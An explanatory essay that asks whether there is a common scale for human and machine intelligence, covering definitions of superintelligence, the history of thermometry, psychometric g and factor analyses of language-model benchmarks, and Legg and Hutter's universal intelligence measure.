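# Is there a theory of intelligence by which machines and people can be compared, and why are social skills the hard case?

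## What would it mean for a machine to be more intelligent than people?

Superintelligence is the usual name for an intelligence far above that of any human. Most people who use the word have computers in mind, although the standard definitions do not require one. Companies have named laboratories after it and American legislators have proposed to ban it, so it matters whether anyone could tell that a machine had reached it.

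### The definitions

Good (1965), a statistician, discussed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* how people might build an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he inferred that such a machine would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers starts from the same passage in *The Singularity*.

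Good's definition is stricter than it looks, because the machine has to beat the best person at every intellectual activity. No living person is at once the best mathematician, the best novelist and the best negotiator. If some clever person stayed ahead in even one activity, the machine would not qualify. The definition includes no list of intellectual activities and no measure of how large a lead counts as "far".

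The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked for slightly less than superiority in all fields. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So under this definition, enormous superiority in some fields does not make up for failure in others, and being unable to hold a conversation counts as a failure.

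Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording mentions neither social skills nor the best humans. Wilks, an AI researcher who thinks little of the book, quotes another version in the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). That version restores the comparison with "the best current human minds", and Wilks notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague.

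The book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. One thinks faster than people, one consists of many smaller intellects working together, and one thinks better in some qualitative way. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares them on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean, because quality, unlike speed, has no unit. Yet claims about superintelligence often use multiples. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes the view he is attacking as one in which machines quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". A multiple like that makes sense only on a scale with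 a true zero and equal steps, such as length.

The word "field" is also ambiguous, because whether a machine leads in practically every field depends on how one counts the fields. Someone who lists mathematics as twenty specialities and social skills as one item will get a different answer from someone who does the reverse.

Writers differ on which people a machine must surpass. Good's standard is the cleverest person, Bostrom's in 1998 is the best brains, and the hypothesis that Thorstad argues against uses the average human. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole", which includes everything people achieve by working together. A machine could easily meet one of these standards without meeting another.

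Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than any of these definitions of superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though its definitions also differ on which people and which tasks. A machine that did every kind of office work about as well as an ordinary employee might count as an AGI, but it would not be superintelligent. A chess program is neither, however well it plays. Wilks points out that definitions of superintelligence have to specify "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

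### Scores, abilities and theories

All these definitions concern abilities, but a test yields only scores. Wilks's example is Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* He thinks it won largely because it could press the button before its rivals, who had to send a signal from brain to arm. He probably overstates this, since pressing the button first is little use to a player without the answers. But his further point holds even if Watson would have won without that advantage. When a person wins a quiz, we infer that she has read widely and understood what she read. We can't infer the same from Watson's score, because it searched a fixed set of documents with what Wilks calls shallow techniques and did not understand the texts.

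Psychologists call a property such as intelligence a construct because we can't observe it directly and have to infer it from test results. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Watson's win suggests that a test with good construct validity for people can have poor construct validity for a machine.

To know which inferences are sound, we would want a theory of intelligence that explains what intelligence is, how to measure it, and what one ability allows us to infer about others. A definition would settle, for instance, whether tact is part of intelligence or a matter of character. The scale needs its own justification, because a list of the abilities that make up intelligence is not enough to determine how to turn them into a number, or whether the step from 100 to 110 is as large as the step from 110 to 120. We might have some basis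 for guessing whether a person who is good at proving theorems is also good at negotiating, but for a machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician, the guess needs a reason that does not rest on human data alone. Such inferences matter in practice because nobody can test a machine in every field.

### The argument

Put together, these points make an argument that superintelligence is a less definite idea than it sounds:

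1. The definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people.
2. To compare them, one needs a common scale on which both have a place.
3. To justify a common scale, one needs a theory of intelligence.
4. No theory of intelligence commands general agreement.
5. So it is unclear when a machine qualifies as a superintelligence.

Critics usually challenge only parts of this argument. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who works on the evaluation of people, animals and machines, challenged nearly all of it in a blog post for Cambridge University Press, which published his book *The Measure of All Minds*. He argued that discussion of the dangers of superintelligence cannot get very far without an effective way to measure intelligence, which he called a conglomerate of behavioural features with no gold standard. (Whether such a conglomerate can have a single scale is a separate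 dispute.) He also thought "human-level" intelligence was becoming harder to defend as a concept, because technology enhances some people's abilities and lets others waste away, and because people and machines increasingly work as hybrids. He still called measurement an urgent research area with large implications for safety, and added that for now the dangerous machines are the ones with too little intelligence to foresee the consequences of what they do.

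*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, criticizes how Bostrom's book uses the word "intelligence". The essay finds three conceptions in the book: the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform, a measurable quantity along a single dimension, like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. It argues that Bostrom equivocates between them, so that each part of his case for danger works under one conception and fails under another. The essay rates four outcomes that the case relies on, but describes its ratings as vague and subjective.

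| Outcome | Range of human tasks | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in intelligence | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the "superpowers", from hacking to social manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals, such as maximising paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change of goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

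The mathematics matters only in the first row. Bostrom writes the growth of intelligence as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is the "optimization power" applied to improving it and R is "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Wilks calls the equation decorative and suspects that Ohm's law inspired it. But if the machine improves itself, so that O = cI for some constant c, and R stays fixed, then dI/dt = (c/R)I and intelligence grows exponentially. The essay objects that this requires a single variable called intelligence, which a range of disparate skills does not provide.

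One of the replies on the forum called the single quantity a red herring, since an AI could make progress on several variables at once. That seems right, because several abilities can grow exponentially together if a gain in each speeds up the others. But whether gains do carry over like this is a question about inference from one ability to another, so we still need a theory. The choice of scale is also a problem, even with one variable. If we replace I with its logarithm, every pair of minds keeps the same order, but the exponential curve becomes a straight line. Unless there is some reason to prefer one scale to the other, we cannot tell from the equation whether intelligence grows explosively or steadily.

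If the equivocation charge succeeds, it damages Bostrom's predictions about what a superintelligence would do. It does much less damage to his definition, which consistently refers to performance across human domains. A defender of the definition can therefore accept much of the essay and still reject the numbered argument.

She might reject the argument at step 2. The definition compares machines and people field by field, so a machine at least as good as the best person in every field, and better in some, would outrank people without any overall scale. This relation is called dominance. The critic will answer that each field still needs its own measure, and that actual machines are better than people in some fields and worse in others. She might also reject step 4, because psychologists have a long-standing body of theory about human abilities, and some computer scientists have proposed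 mathematical definitions meant to cover any agent. One of them is Marcus Hutter. His *Can Intelligence Explode?* considers what it could mean for intelligence to explode, a question he thought Chalmers had not addressed. Or she could accept steps 1 to 4 and not be troubled by step 5, since people know when they have left a town even though it has no exact edge.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to starting from step 1 at all. They oppose treating AI as "akin to a separate species". In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they complain that relying on the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence has clouded reasoning about advanced AI, and they propose to talk about capability and power instead. They could accept the argument's conclusion and treat it as a reason to make that change.

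### Temperature before thermodynamics

The history of the thermometer is a problem for step 3 of the critic's argument, the claim that a scale needs a theory. Daniel Fahrenheit built his mercury thermometer in the early eighteenth century. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes that physicists firmly established the conservation of energy only after 1850, but it also warns that the precise construction and calibration of thermometers do rely on theories of heat.

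The early makers of thermometers faced much the same problem as someone with an intelligence test. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement in his book on the subject, and NYU's lecture slides *Inventing Temperature* lay out the steps. We want to measure a quantity X that we cannot observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law, X = f(Y), but to test the law we would already have to know X. For an intelligence test, X is intelligence and Y is the test score.

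The problem of measuring temperature was practical as well as philosophical. If thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water are each marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, then when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

Even the two fixed points were hard to establish, as *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains, retelling Chang's account. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry, when the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. He then heated the water to 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The more reliable standard turned out to be the temperature of steam at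 a specified pressure, measured with the thermometer above the water.

De Luc also tried to choose between the liquids by theory. He reasoned that when equal amounts of freezing and boiling water are mixed, the true temperature of the mixture is halfway between the two. On his 80-degree scale that is 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while spirit read 33.7 and water 19.2. But his reasoning assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected this assumption, so the test persuaded only people who already shared De Luc's view.

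Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, got further in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, a condition he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other over a similar range. These results gave Regnault a reason to use air instead of mercury at high temperatures without relying on any theory of what heat is. They did not prove that air gives the true temperature, and a thermometer filled with another gas drifted almost 3 degrees away from the air thermometer.

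So the instruments had to agree on fixed points under stated conditions, and instruments of the same kind then had to agree with each other between those points. The second requirement assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation, which is much less than a theory. The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues more generally that, in an important sense, certifying a quantity by measurement comes before theorising about it, though not necessarily earlier in time.

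Intelligence could conceivably be measured against fixed points, as temperature is. Isaac Newton's temperature scale set 0 at the freezing point of water and 12 at the temperature of a healthy human body, according to NIST, the American standards institute. "The best human brains" could serve as a fixed point if researchers specified which people, on which tasks and under what conditions. They would then have to show that different tests of the same ability, such as persuasion, rank the same people and machines in the same order.

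Still, Regnault's method does only one of the jobs of a theory, which is to support a scale. It did not show him what heat was, and an intelligence test that passed his check would not show whether a machine that reasons well also handles people well. The method also depends on everybody meaning the same thing by the word for what is being measured. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018), a conference abstract on Chang's approach, describes this as a limit, because scientists can standardise the meaning of "temperature" but not of "quality of life". Logical reasoning may be more like temperature in this respect, while social skills look more like quality of life, since people in different places do not agree on what it is to treat someone well.

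## Does psychology have a theory of intelligence that carries over to machines?

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century. Their best-supported finding is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists can describe this pattern precisely and make predictions from it, but they disagree about its cause. The cause matters for machines because they may lack it.

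### How the general factor is found

Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We rescale each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Because every pair of tests has the same correlation, the weights are equal, at 1/√3 each.

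The plain sum of the scores has a variance of 6, made up of three variances of 1 and six covariances of 0.5 (each pair counts twice). The weighted sum multiplies every score by 1/√3, which divides the variance by 3 and leaves 2. This is the eigenvalue of the first component, and since the total variance is 3, the component accounts for two thirds of it. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1 and the first component would account for only a third. For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

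Factor analysis, a related method, splits each score into a part that the tests share and a part specific to one test. A single shared factor reproduces the correlations in our example if each test's correlation with it, called a loading, is √0.5, or about 0.71, because the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. The factor accounts for the square of the loading, or half, of each test's variance. So the same correlations give "two thirds of the variance" by components, "half of the variance" by factor analysis, and "all of the common variance" if we leave out the part specific to each test. Researchers report all three kinds of figure, which makes their results look more comparable than they are.

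The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the positive correlations in 1904 and proposed the general factor, or g, to explain them. According to Ilić and Gignac, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores in human samples. They also cite studies that found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer.

### The standard classification of abilities

Some tests correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would predict. For example, vocabulary scores correlate more with general-knowledge scores than with mental-rotation scores. The standard classification, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, uses such clusters to build a hierarchy with g at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *More than just 1 g* points out that Spearman's model had only g and the individual tests.

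Ilić and Gignac picked out the seven broad abilities that researchers study most and tried to match them with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to test AI models.

| Broad ability | A test for people | AI benchmarks matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning: solving unfamiliar problems | Completing a pattern of figures | HellaSwag, GSM8K, some elementary mathematics |
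| Comprehension-knowledge: knowledge that a culture values | Vocabulary | None directly; exam questions on law, health and so on belong to a closely related ability |
| Quantitative knowledge | Arithmetic | Mathematics exam questions |
| Reading and writing | Questions about a passage | WinoGrande, history exam passages |
| Visual processing | Mental rotation | None |
| Short-term memory | Repeating a list of digits | None |
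| Processing speed | Judging an image shown very briefly | None |

CHC theory gives psychologists tests with known properties, and for people it supports inferences from one score to others, but it leaves open what intelligence is. Researchers disagree even about the top of the hierarchy. The usual view puts fluid reasoning closest to g, perhaps identical with it, while *More than just 1 g* describes a second line of research that favours accumulated knowledge. This disagreement matters a lot for judging the intelligence of a machine that has absorbed much of the internet.

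At least one proposed score for AGI uses CHC theory, so some AI researchers think the theory transfers to machines. But using it this way requires deciding which ability each benchmark measures, and competent researchers disagree. In HellaSwag, for example, the task is to choose the sentence that most plausibly continues a scene. Ilić and Gignac classify it as fluid reasoning, whereas Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, label it domain knowledge. Psychologists can settle such questions about human tests using decades of correlations between scores, but the benchmark labels rest on a judgement about what a person would need in order to answer.

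### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was a single underlying ability, which he likened to mental energy. In our example, each score would depend equally on this ability and on something specific to the test.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead, in 2006, that separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary gets more out of arithmetic lessons, and a child who reasons well picks up words faster. In a simple version of their model, each ability ends up at its own natural level K plus a fraction of the sum of the other abilities. With three abilities and a fraction of one fifth, the first is x₁ = K₁ + 0.2(x₂ + x₃), and the other two follow the same pattern. Solving the three equations makes x₁ proportional to 4K₁ + K₂ + K₃, and x₂ proportional to K₁ + 4K₂ + K₃. If the three K's are unrelated to each other and each has a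 variance of 1, the variance of each sum is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 and their covariance is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The two abilities therefore correlate at 9/18, or 0.5, as in our example, even though this model has no common ability.

A third group of theories attributes the correlations to overlap in the processes that the tests draw on. Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1916, and Kovacs and Conway revived it a century later with an account in which general processes, such as those that control attention, take part in many different tasks. Suppose the vocabulary test draws on processes A and B, the arithmetic test on B and C, and the rotation test on A and C. If the processes are independent and have equal variance, and each score is the sum of two of them, any two tests share one process and correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis then yields a general factor with loadings of 0.71, although no process takes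 part in all three tests.

These three tests alone could never show which explanation is right, but the explanations have different consequences for anyone building a mind. If there is a single ability, improving it would raise every score. If the processes overlap, improving process B would improve vocabulary and arithmetic but not mental rotation. And if children's abilities correlate because each ability helped the others grow, we would need to know whether anything similar happens when a machine is trained.

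Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, published in 1983, differs from the others because it predicts that the correlations should be small rather than explaining them. Gardner distinguished linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily and two kinds of personal intelligence. If these were separate, a person's verbal score would be almost no help in predicting their spatial score. But verbal and spatial scores correlate positively, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites replications of the general pattern of positive correlations across diverse tests and populations. A defender of Gardner can fairly reply that ordinary test batteries contain little music or dancing, but that does not explain the correlation between verbal and spatial abilities, which psychologists have tested extensively.

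Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes them. One can accept psychometric g while rejecting psychological g. Psychometric g is useful. Krakauer cites research in which it strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and other research in which g-factors from independently constructed test batteries correlated above 0.95. This resembles the comparability that Regnault demanded of his thermometers.

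Predicting one test score from another does not require knowing why the tests correlate. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one will on average score one standard deviation above average on the other, with a typical error of 0.87 standard deviations. This forecast is equally good whether the correlation comes from a single ability, abilities that strengthen one another, or shared processes, as long as the next test-taker comes from the same population. Machines do not come from that population, so the forecast can't be assumed to hold for them.

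In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring remarked in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that intelligence is what the tests test. The essay starts from solid regularities: people get similar scores when they repeat a test, different tests show roughly the same differences between people, and children steadily improve while adults change little. People tend to quote the remark as a joke at the expense of psychologists, but for a population with such regularities it is a defensible starting point, since the scores carry information even before anybody has explained them. It is a poor definition for machines, because a machine built to pass the tests would be intelligent by definition.

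### Why the human factor does not transfer by itself

A general factor summarises how people differ, not how any one of them thinks. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor, yet every mind would work as before. A correlation across people can even be reversed within one person. Practised typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but any typist makes more mistakes when she hurries.

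The existence of a general factor of intelligence (g) in people implies nothing about the inside of a single machine. Following the statistical meaning of g, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) suggest in *Defining Intelligence* that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to positive correlations among the scores of AI systems, however high or low those scores are. This is consistent with how psychologists speak of people, who show a general factor at every level of ability. But under this usage, a group of weak chatbots could have AGI if the ones that did better on one test also did better on the others. People who predict AGI or superintelligence are making a claim about level of ability, which correlations among scores cannot support.

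Comparing levels requires measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Put more exactly, two test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Imagine a reasoning test with this item:

> A snail sits at the bottom of a 10-metre well. Each day it climbs 3 metres and each night it slips back 2. On which day does it get out?

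Suppose a snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. It gets out on the eighth day, although the tenth is a tempting answer, because it starts the eighth day at 7 metres and reaches the top before it can slip. A person who has never met the puzzle has to work this out. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) may have read the puzzle and its answer many times in training, so its correct answer may come from memory rather than reasoning. If the snail does not slip at night, it gets out on the fourth day, and most people will find the question easier. A model that has memorised the original may still answer "the eighth", so the change may make the question harder for the model.

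Memorised answers can raise a total score substantially. Suppose a person and a model would each solve 60 per cent of reasoning problems that are new to them. If the model has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the test, it gets all of those right and 60 per cent of the rest, for a score of 72. Its 12-point lead over the person comes entirely from memorisation. Invariance can also fail in the other direction. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a problem, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically altered a model's score.

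After Watson's victory at *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new battery of IQ tests for computers. In the harder version of his challenge, which Ilić and Gignac describe, the builders could not add data or algorithms to suit the tests. New questions would prevent computers from relying on memorised answers, but they would not guarantee that a test measures the same ability in people and machines. Repeating back forty digits takes extraordinary short-term memory in a person but is trivial for a language model, because the digits are still in its input.

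Psychologists check invariance between groups of people by testing whether the items have the same loadings and the same relative difficulty in each group. Doing this for people and machines would require many of both to answer the same items. The studies that look for a general factor in AI models analyse only models' scores.

### A general factor among AI models

These studies treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extreme possibilities. One is that every benchmark measures a separate ability, unrelated to the others, which is the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. The other is that a single general factor accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

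The results are much closer to a single factor, except in the earliest study, where Burnell and colleagues found three. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. With only 29 language models for 27 tasks, their statistical model fitted the data badly, as they acknowledge. One index of fit was 0.70, below the conventional minimum of 0.9. The three factors also correlate with each other (0.22 to 0.51), so there may be a general factor above them.

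Later studies, most of which covered more models, usually found one large factor. The two with the newest data, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), are not fully independent of each other because both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Result |
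|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, together 82% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor, 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Largest of five factors, 72% of common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | – | One factor, 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | First component, 90% of total variance |
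| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | First component, 79% of total variance |

The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule for when to stop counting. Zhu mentions a study that found eight factors among 60 models. In all the studies, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, and this tendency is stronger than it is among people.

Part of the difference comes from random error, which weakens a test's correlations and is greater in people because they get tired and distracted. Ilić and Gignac estimate the reliability of ordinary IQ subtests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, against a median of 0.97 for their benchmarks. If two human abilities truly correlated at 0.6, scores on tests with a reliability of 0.8 would correlate at only 0.48. The benchmarks are also more alike than the parts of a good IQ test, since all 12 are verbal or mathematical. Verbal subtests for people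 correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, closer to the models' 0.73 but still below it.

The rest of the CHC hierarchy, which organises human scores well, did not carry over to models. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four broad abilities under the general factor, but when they fitted this structure to the data, some variances came out negative, which is impossible. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had assigned to reading, but at only 0.58 with GSM8K, which they had grouped with HellaSwag under fluid reasoning. They ended up with the general factor and one weaker factor that combined reading and specialised knowledge. They point out that these two are hard to separate in people as well. Their benchmarks may have been poor measures of the four abilities. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has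 been taught.

### Do size and training explain it?

If you gave an arithmetic test and a vocabulary test to a group of children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children with others of the same age. Collections of AI models have the same problem, because they mix old models with new ones and small models with enormous ones. The general factor in their scores might just reflect how much money and effort went into each model.

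Model size partly explains why scores on different tests correlate. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters, and size accounted for about a quarter of the differences between models. Kearns tested the explanation more directly by predicting each score from the model's size and then correlating what was left over. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about what psychologists find in people.

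Kearns nevertheless argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. The evidence is a statistical model in which size influences the abilities and two factors of similar weight, with 41 and 36 per cent of the common variance, replace the dominant one. But Kearns also fitted a version without size to the same data, and the split was almost the same, at 41 and 37 per cent. Both versions used transformed scores, which stretch out differences near the top and bottom of each test, so the transformation, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the factor. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to other data, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent. The general factor's apparent dominance therefore depends on the scale, as the shape of Bostrom's growth curve did.

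Developers mostly do not publish the number of parameters in their newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the data are also compatible with no drop, or with one of more than 30 points. When Krakauer made the same kind of adjustment with 19 models, the share of the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Later models are better partly because of real progress, as Zhu notes, so removing the effect of the date may also remove some real general ability.

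Krakauer thinks that the general factor is now weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four later ones. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to establish this. Krakauer also subtracted the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If the five remainders vary about equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25 whether or not any model has specialised.

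In all of these analyses, most of the general factor remains after the adjustment, but that doesn't show that it is a general ability. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers optimise them for well-known benchmarks. Krakauer points out that both practices could produce positive correlations by themselves, and leaderboards record neither, so no one can adjust for them as Kearns adjusted for size. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word, which suggests that training can improve one ability while weakening another.

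As with people, models' test scores are easier to predict than to explain. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors raised this to 81 per cent with the best-fitting statistical methods. So a model's general score on a leaderboard is a decent guide to how it will do on another, similar benchmark. How far this extends to handling people is much less clear. The closest test in Zhu's battery is τ²-Bench, in which a model has to help a simulated customer. It formed a branch of its own when Zhu grouped the benchmarks by similarity, and it was the only one of the four work benchmarks for which the three factors gave no clear improvement over the simple average.

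## Can intelligence be defined for any agent, human or not?

Psychologists' theories of intelligence are based on differences between people, and machines may not differ from one another in the same ways. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this problem by defining intelligence for any agent, meaning anything that acts to achieve a goal, before comparing people and machines.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from existing definitions of intelligence. They collected more than 70, according to Chen (2026) in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. One psychologist defined it as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems" and another as the capacity to learn or profit by experience. Legg and Hutter noticed that such definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. The individual can succeed or fail, so it must have a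 goal, and it has to learn, so it cannot fully know its surroundings in advance. They combined these features in one sentence, defining intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Their definition does not mention these capacities, although a statement signed by 52 experts on intelligence lists all three. An agent could get the same effect from capacities that people lack, so we can measure a machine's intelligence without first settling whether it "really" reasons.

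Chen objects that definitions based on adapting to an environment include too much. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, but hardly anyone would call them intelligent. A defender can reply that a tardigrade achieves very little in most environments, but that reply depends on how we define a "wide range" of environments. Researchers also disagree on the wording. In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, only 56 per cent of respondents agreed with the most popular of nine definitions, by the computer scientist Pei Wang, which adds that the agent must adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources.

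### A sum over all possible environments

Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition makes the "wide range" exact by including every environment that a computer could simulate. The agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The reward takes the place of instructions, because explaining a goal in words fails even with an animal as clever as a dog. The agent's intelligence is then

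Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that fixes what it does after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. In the version that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, analyse, later rewards count for less and V always lies between 0 and 1.
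- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment's behaviour on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine must be universal, which means that it can run any program.

The factor 2^(−K) gives simple environments more weight. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the chance. So the score is roughly the reward an agent could expect in a world whose program was written this way.

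The usual justification for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses, which does not by itself justify giving more weight to success in simple environments when we judge an agent.

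The weighting may also undervalue social skills. A program that simulates a realistic human being, with moods and a memory, is presumably far longer than one that simulates a number puzzle. If it is 1,000 bits longer, success with the simulated person counts 2^1000 times less than success with the puzzle. Shorter programs might produce people indirectly, for example by simulating physics from a simple starting point, but nobody knows how long they would be.

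No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search through the environments in order and run the first one whose K is above a million bits. If that longer program took up 10,000 bits, it would describe in 10,000 bits an environment whose shortest description is over a million bits, which is a contradiction.

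We can still approach K from above by running more and more candidate programs, but we can never be sure that no shorter one exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

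Uncomputability alone would not rule out the measure, since an approximate ranking might be good enough. A harder problem is that K depends on the reference machine. A machine with a built-in command for drawing a chessboard can describe chess in fewer bits than a machine without one.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent X scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while agent Y scores 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. On one reference machine, A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5. On another, A takes 5 and B takes 3.

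| Reference machine | Weight of A | Weight of B | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A costs 3 bits, B costs 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| A costs 5 bits, B costs 3 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.109 |

Agent X is almost twice as intelligent as agent Y on the first machine and about half as intelligent on the second, although neither has changed. If A is a logic puzzle and B is a negotiation, the choice of machine determines whether the puzzle-solver or the negotiator is more intelligent.

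Changing the reference machine provably changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. This makes the choice harmless for some purposes. An ideal predictor, for instance, makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if it uses a different machine. But K is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, so a constant of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. In the earlier example, changing each value of K by two bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

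Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights them by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It therefore gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, as long as both use the same weights.
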